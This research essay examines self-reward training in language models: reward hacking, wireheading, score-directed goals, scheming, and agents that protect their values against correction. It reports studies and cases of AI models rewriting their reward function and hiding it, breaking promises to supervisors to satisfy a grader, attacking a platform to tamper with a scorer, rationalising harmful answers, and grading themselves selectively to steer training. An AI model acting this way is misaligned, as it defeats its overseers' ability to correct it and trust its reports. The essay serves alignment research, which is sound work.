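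In the Box Moving task, the agent is supposed to move a box up by stepping on arrows that push it up or down. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, but collecting it repeatedly means stepping on arrows that push the box down. The copy that learns from this reward heads for the bottom cell. The frozen reward model was not trained on the bonus, so it gives that policy a low score and the method rejects the transition. The method doesn't reject a reward merely because it is surprising. In a variant where the bonus is at the top and doesn't interfere with the task, the method accepts every transition and the agent learns the best policy.

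The look-ahead is essential, because comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking when Opryshko and colleagues tried it. One update hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the reward model and value function have already learned to favour the new behaviour. The same could happen in self-reward if a developer checked each small update but let the judge change along with the policy.

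Suppose the evaluator's estimate of each policy's average return is always within ε of the true value, which is the return under the reward the designer intended. The method is then guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. For example, suppose ε = 3 and the true returns are 100 without a transition and 93 with it. The evaluator's estimate must be at least 97 for the first policy and at most 96 for the second, so the method rejects the transition.

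The guarantee applies to one comparison at a time, so small losses could accumulate over many accepted transitions. It also assumes that the evaluator is accurate. In most of the gridworld experiments, γ was 0.95 and the simulations ran for 30 steps, so an error of 0.01 in every predicted reward could add up to about 0.16, not counting errors in the value function.

### Results and the role of clean data

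Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. The hacks included a switch that changed the reward for rocks from −1 to +10, a hidden button that a robot arm could hold for a bonus of 50, and faulty sensors that gave running robots too much reward for certain movements. Ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards. In all seven cases, agents using the new method ended up performing the intended task about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

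The reward model provided much of this protection even without testing transitions. In another experiment, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training, used its predictions as the reward, and let the agent learn from every transition. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Testing transitions helped most clearly in a gridworld where a supervisor penalises a shortcut but is present only half the time. There, nine of the ten runs with the frozen reward model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

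Both approaches need initial data without any hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers first trained the agents on versions with the opportunity to hack removed. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faulty rewards. Without the initial training, agents in the Box Moving gridworld hacked as much as ordinary ones. After 300 steps of training, all ten avoided the hack, though most hadn't yet learned the best policy. The evaluator therefore didn't need to come from an expert agent, but it did need to rank the hack below doing the task as intended.

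An unfamiliar setting can disrupt that ranking. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors on the grid from one to ten, a purely visual change, the method rejected hacks less consistently. The method also offers no protection if the initial rewards already favour the wrong behaviour. For example, a boat-racing agent that has learned to value collecting boosts could go round in circles collecting them with the evaluator's approval.

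In the tomato-watering task, the agent also needed an accurate model of the world, because it can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. A simulation based on what the agent sees would then show only watered tomatoes, and even an uncorrupted reward model would give it a high score. The method worked only because Opryshko and colleagues supplied a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. Stepping into the bucket is input tampering, which protecting the reward function doesn't prevent.

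### Applying the test to self-reward

These experiments show that an evaluator can protect itself if it starts out accurate enough and training uses it to test a change before making that change. In ordinary self-reward training, the judge scores answers, and the optimiser then changes the weights without using the judge to check whether the resulting model would be better.

A developer could add one. They could train two copies of the model, one with a new batch of self-graded answers and one without it, and have a frozen copy of the current judge score new answers from both. They would keep the batch only if the copy trained on it scored at least as well as the other. In Zhou's experiments, however, this test would probably have approved the harmful training, since the frozen original judge accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. The test only blocks changes that the current judge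 scores badly, so it misses training that exploits the judge's errors to score well. A judge that committed to its own solution before grading would be a better choice on problems it can solve.

The test could also miss drift in the judge. An update that made the judge more lenient without immediately changing the answers would pass, unless the trial training ran long enough for the leniency to affect them. To catch this, the developer would also need to check the new judge on a fixed set of labelled answers.

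A recent system avoids these problems by measuring results in its environment. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter language model that does household tasks in a text-based simulation and edits its own weights between work sessions. It compares each edited version with the unedited one on the same practice tasks, then tests any promising edit on 256 reserved tasks that it hasn't used during that session. Over four editing sessions it kept one edit, which raised the share of new tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. In another session, an edit seemed to help in small tests but not on the reserved tasks, so the agent withdrew it. The simulation determines whether a task is complete, so an edit to the agent's weights can't loosen the standard. No simulation can provide such a check for essays or research ideas, where self-reward would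 be most useful.

### Preserving mistakes

An agent that protects its current values also protects any errors in them. For example, the TI-considering agent that starts out valuing rocks avoids the user who would correct it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that a realistic agent may disable its own ability to learn new values, or stop exploring because exploration lowers its expected utility in the short run. A change that looks good by the agent's current values can also damage later learning. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), an agent keeps its general guarantees of being able to learn if there is a limit to how complex its predictors could become through such changes, and loses them otherwise.

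Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated evaluator could entrench bad preferences. Under their method, the agent doesn't plan to resist correction, and a developer could still replace the reward model directly. But correcting the rewards in the environment might not work. If an agent's initial data had taught it to value rocks, and the developer then began rewarding diamonds, the new rewards would differ from the agent's predictions and trigger a test. The copy trained on them would gather diamonds, the old reward model would give it a low score, and the method would discard the correction as a suspected hack.

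## What self-reward could teach a model to want

The agents in Opryshko and colleagues' experiments protected their values because the researchers had built a test into the training procedure. Self-reward training usually has no such test, and nobody gives the model a goal beforehand. Anything the model ends up wanting has to come from whatever the updates happened to strengthen.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

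A model that was trained on its own grades and now gives itself full marks might contain an internal evaluator of quality. On this hypothesis, the model already estimated how well its work was going, and answers that did well on this estimate tended to get good grades, so training gave the estimate more influence over what the model writes.

The model might instead have only a self-reinforcing disposition. It would have started out giving high grades, or writing confident answers, slightly more often than the alternatives, and each update would have made it do so more often. As in Ding's simulations, nothing in the model would compare outcomes.

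The remaining hypothesis is that the model learns a score-directed goal, which is to obtain high scores for their own sake. A model with this goal represents the score, predicts which answers will earn a high one, and writes those answers because of that prediction. Training strengthens this process because the process earns high scores on almost any graded task.

All three hypotheses can predict the same text on the training questions. They come apart when a researcher changes the situation.

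| Change | Internal evaluator of quality | Self-reinforcing disposition | Score-directed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will grade the answer | Still checks and repairs its work | Writes as before | Makes less effort, or behaves unpredictably |
| The judge will reject the right answer | Gives the right answer | Gives whatever training made likely | Gives the answer the judge will accept |
| The model may choose its judge | Chooses the accurate one | Has no stable preference | Chooses the lenient one |
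| A new route to a high score appears | Ignores it unless it improves the work | Ignores it | Takes it |

The predictions for the evaluator assume that it still tracks quality. Self-reward could instead retune it to favor the kinds of answers the judge scored highly during training, and the model would then write such answers without representing a score at all. A new way to get a high score would distinguish this from a score-directed goal. If the judge starts giving full marks to any answer that ends in a particular word, a model with a score-directed goal has a reason to add the word, but a model with only a retuned evaluator does not.

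A model may also pass these tests for reasons unrelated to self-reward. Given a choice between a strict judge and a lenient one, it may pick the strict one because earlier training taught it to sound conscientious. A better test would show the model each judge's past verdicts without labeling the judges strict or lenient, then compare its choices with those of a copy trained on an answer key.

### Why reward need not become the aim

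Some alignment researchers object to treating reward as something the agent wants. Their reason is that reward updates strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded output, and that computation need not be about reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But no thought about the button has ever led to a reward, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no motive to press it. If the robot wants tidy rooms by then, it might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

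Training selects for high reward and, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it, such as a full bin. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

Proponents of this argument restrict it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a model of the world to plan with. Most self-reward training uses such methods. Proponents also assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. That is doubtful for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. At least one proponent conceded in 2025 that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts.

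Self-reward weakens the argument further when the model writes its own grade. Proponents advise keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do, but a model that grades itself can press it in every output. It doesn't need to discover that high grades are possible, since it already writes some. If the update covers the grade, training strengthens computation about grades, though this computation might still be no more than a tendency to write "1.0" after a summary. A goal seems more likely to form if the model reasons in writing about which grade it will get, because the update then reinforces that reasoning too. It seems least likely under majority voting, where the model may never process its score.

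Another argument for expecting score-directed goals doesn't depend on how the model receives its grade. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a process that selects cognitive patterns by the behaviour they cause. Narrow habits can earn full reward on familiar tasks. But when a new kind of task arrives and no habit fits, a model can still do well by acting on its knowledge of what would score well, so the update strengthens the general motive to score well. According to the same analysis, narrow habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Self-reward often uses one judge with one prompt for everything, so a fixed set of habits that suit that judge could earn much of the reward.

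### When planning favours wireheading

The argument from policy gradients doesn't apply to an agent that learns a value function and plans with it. Such an agent imagines several courses of action, predicts the total future reward of each, and picks the best. If its predictions were perfectly accurate, it would assign a very high value to seizing the reward signal, because that plan would produce a lot of reward. The agent could then wirehead without ever having tried it. Designers may therefore not want the most accurate value function they can get.

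People's cravings seem to be an inaccurate guide to how rewarding direct brain stimulation would be. Someone can believe that an electrode in the right part of the brain would feel wonderful and still not crave it, because the part of the brain that produces cravings learns from experience and has had none with electrodes.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* examines when such a craving would form. Its planning agent has desires about things in its own world model, such as candy or friendship. Whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected, a simple learning process edits these desires, crediting whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. If it was thinking about the reward signal itself, it may come to want that signal. It could develop a weak wireheading drive, which favours more reward when other things are equal, or a strong one, which outweighs every other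 desire. On this account, most people have at most the weak kind.

Whether the drive forms depends partly on timing, because the learning process may mainly credit thoughts that come just before the reward. It also depends on what the agent learned first. Once the thought of candy accurately predicts the reward from candy, no prediction error is left to correct, so learning about brain signals later doesn't create a desire for them.

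A simple learning rule shows what this could mean for self-reward. Let x₁ be 1 if an answer is right and x₂ be 1 if the judge will accept it, with both 0 otherwise. The agent predicts its reward as a weighted sum, then corrects the weights by its error:

$$\hat r = w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad \Delta w_i=\eta\,(r-\hat r)\,x_i$$

Suppose the agent has learned to value only correctness, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. While the judge makes no mistakes, every prediction is right and neither weight changes. Then the judge accepts a wrong answer. The predicted reward is 0 but the actual reward is 1. Only x₂ is active, so with a learning rate η of 0.5, w₂ rises to 0.5. For the next right answer, the predicted reward is 1.5 but the actual reward is 1, so both weights fall by 0.25, to w₁ = 0.75 and w₂ = 0.25. If the judge keeps accepting both right and wrong answers, w₁ approaches 0 and w₂ approaches 1, because acceptance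 determines the reward.

In this example, the agent learns to value acceptance over correctness because the judge makes mistakes. The agent must also be able to distinguish the two, which is difficult if it shares weights with the judge and makes the same mistakes. The common methods for training language models on self-reward, such as DPO and GRPO, don't learn a value function of this kind. But the argument would still apply to a model that uses its written reasoning to plan and to predict how each plan would score.

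### What there is to maximise

In self-reward training, "reward" can refer to several things that a model could want. When a model grades its own summary, it writes digits, a program reads them as a number, another program subtracts a baseline, and an optimiser changes the weights. As long as these vary together, training can't distinguish a model that wants the digits from one that wants the weight update.

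A model can wirehead without having a goal about reward, since a habit of writing "1.0" is enough. Whether a model learns this habit in training depends on how widely training searches and how easily the model can produce the behaviour, and writing "1.0" is very easy.

The candidate goals lead to different behaviour if the developer stops using the grade as the reward. Training then no longer favours high grades, but a model that wants to write high grades has no reason to stop. Africa and Ting add that a model aware of its situation might keep inflating its grades to influence people's decisions about deploying it.

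### Whether a network has a goal at all

These hypotheses assume that there is a fact about whether a model has a goal. Goal realism is the view that a network contains a goal that is separate from its behavioural tendencies and explains what the network does. According to goal reductionism, talk of goals only summarises those tendencies.

The dispute grew out of the worry about scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a huge variety of long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training, and few of them are what the developer intended, so training will probably produce one of the others. Critics answer that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since far more functions do that than generalise, yet in practice networks mostly generalise.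 They also argue that counting goals in this way makes sense only if a network has something like a separate part that could hold any goal while the rest stayed the same, and they see no reason for training to produce one.

Even an explicit internal objective needn't be the system's goal, they say. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough proposals, the planner would choose plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, but it wouldn't plot to hack the classifier. Similarly, choosing the highest-rated programs in Zhou's experiment selected ones that fooled the judge, although nothing in the system was trying to deceive it. But these programs couldn't have interfered with the judge, so the experiment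 doesn't show what a more capable planner would do.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that it is only a rough guide for people who don't know what training favours. The finding that networks generalise doesn't settle whether training favours schemers, because a schemer may pursue the same goal on new data as on old. They also think reductionism overlooks how people's aims help explain their actions. Someone who books a flight because she wants to be in New York has a mental representation of that aim, which helps explain the booking. If an AI system reasons in the same way, its goals are more than a summary of its habits.

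Carlsmith, who wrote a report on scheming, describes a spectrum from clean to messy goal-directedness. A system with clean goal-directedness has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing it, so a small change to the goal redirects everything else. In a messy system, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires. People are probably somewhere in between, since they can plan for an unfamiliar task but also take a cookie from the jar without having decided to.

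If language models are messy, self-reward would have to change many habits to turn one into a score-seeker, and it might change them in only some situations. Carlsmith also suggests that a messy agent may do a job worse when the job is only a means to something else. An animal-rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for charity will probably be less efficient than someone who enjoys the work. By the same reasoning, a model that writes proofs only for the score might write slightly worse proofs than one whose habits suit mathematics. A judge would penalise the worse proofs only if it could see the difference.

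Self-reward gives each side of the dispute some support. Ding's simulations favour the reductionists, because they show the outward signs of reward-seeking but contain no goal. Realists can point out that a self-judging model will score any answer on request, which brings it closer to having an explicit objective than most networks. But the model doesn't have to use these scores when it writes. Even the value axis, which affects how Qwen3-8B writes, seems to reflect the model's confidence in its current course rather than what it would choose.

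*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure is how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. If there is cheese, the mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants that particular piece, any food, or just something yellow. Self-reward has the same problem, because high grades, a particular judge's approval and answers that look right may coincide throughout training.

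Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the small networks only classified points and chose no actions, and studies of language models usually examine activations rather than raw weights. The objection also doesn't rule out the tests in the table, which compare what a model does in specified situations and so don't require a general measure of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching how agents behave in simulated environments.

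### Score-directed motives under outside graders

Nobody appears to have run these tests on a model trained on self-reward. The available evidence comes from models whose rewards or scores came from an external source.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a version of its own training code. The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. The researchers had never trained it to do either. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to rewrite its reward function in 100,000 trials.

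The setup made tampering more likely because the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for planning. The result still shows that cheating learned in one setting can spread to tampering with the reward process. But either a general tendency to cheat or a desire for reward could have produced this behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested more directly whether a model acts on what it believes will score well. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model acts on the grader's preferences, the two copies should behave differently.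 The researchers fine-tuned the models instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew over training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less.

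Training that rewarded cheating on coding tests made models respond more strongly to the grader's supposed preferences. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reversing the grader's supposed preference about coding style changed the model's style by 33 percentage points before such training and by 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15. A habit of editing test files wouldn't explain this, because the documents never mentioned editing them. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. They acknowledge that their trend over training comes from a single run of one model family.

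According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly. The broader misbehaviour doesn't have to come from one consistent goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an Anthropic model that seemed to care about reward hacking when coding but behaved well in chat, which fits Carlsmith's messy picture.

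In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. This resembles the last row of the table, where a model with a score-directed goal takes a new route to a high score. But the stated reasons may not have been the real causes of what the agents did, and they don't show whether the agents wanted the score for its own sake.

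These results make it a realistic possibility that language models in general could learn the goal of getting high scores, but they are weaker evidence about self-reward. Representing an outside grader is useful because the model has to predict what that grader will reward. When a model judges its own answers, it may already tend to give answers it would accept, and it could earn high scores without representing a judge.

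Researchers could adapt the document method to self-reward by writing documents that describe what the model's own judge supposedly prefers. These documents might change how the judge scores as well as what the model expects, so the researchers could use a frozen copy of the judge for scoring. If the model's answers followed the invented preferences, that would suggest a score-directed goal rather than a disposition, which the documents should leave largely unchanged.

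### Goals that outlast training

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that motives producing the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and needs no unnecessary reasoning about means. Schemers need such reasoning because they seek reward only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, because both adjust their behaviour to the grader.

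A model that wants only a high score on its current answer has no reason to resist training, because the next update wouldn't affect that score even if it made the model indifferent to scores. A model that wants something beyond the current episode does have a reason to resist, because a later version with different goals wouldn't pursue it. It is then in the same position as the agents that preserve their reward function. This also applies to a model that wants high scores forever, so a score-directed goal isn't automatically harmless. Even a model that cares only about its current score might try to take over the reward process if that would raise the score.

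A developer could test whether a model wants reward or influence after training by credibly offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants reward should accept, even if this leads the developer to retrain it. One that wants influence after training should decline, to keep its motive hidden.

Self-reward would give a scheming model unusual power over its own training, because its grades determine the updates. If it gave full marks to every answer in a group, the advantages would be zero and those answers wouldn't change its weights. By grading selectively, it could reinforce behaviour that served its goal. But a model that writes "1.0" out of habit would also give every answer full marks, so inflated grades alone are no evidence of scheming. Stronger evidence would be inflation that appeared mainly where honest grades would train the model away from its goal.

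Carlsmith thinks scheming may also require cleaner goal-directedness than most tasks do. A helpful assistant can rely on habits that work, but a schemer has to base its good behaviour on a calculation about its future power and be ready to stop when that calculation changes. Habits that self-reward strengthens for their own sake fit this description poorly.

Training can also change a model's values despite what it was taught earlier. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training.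 By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Models taught the rules without the one against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

The rules did affect the models' reasoning. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models first argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. A separate model graded these answers. If a model that reasoned this way graded its own answers, it might accept the same excuse, and training would then reinforce both the excuse and the answer.
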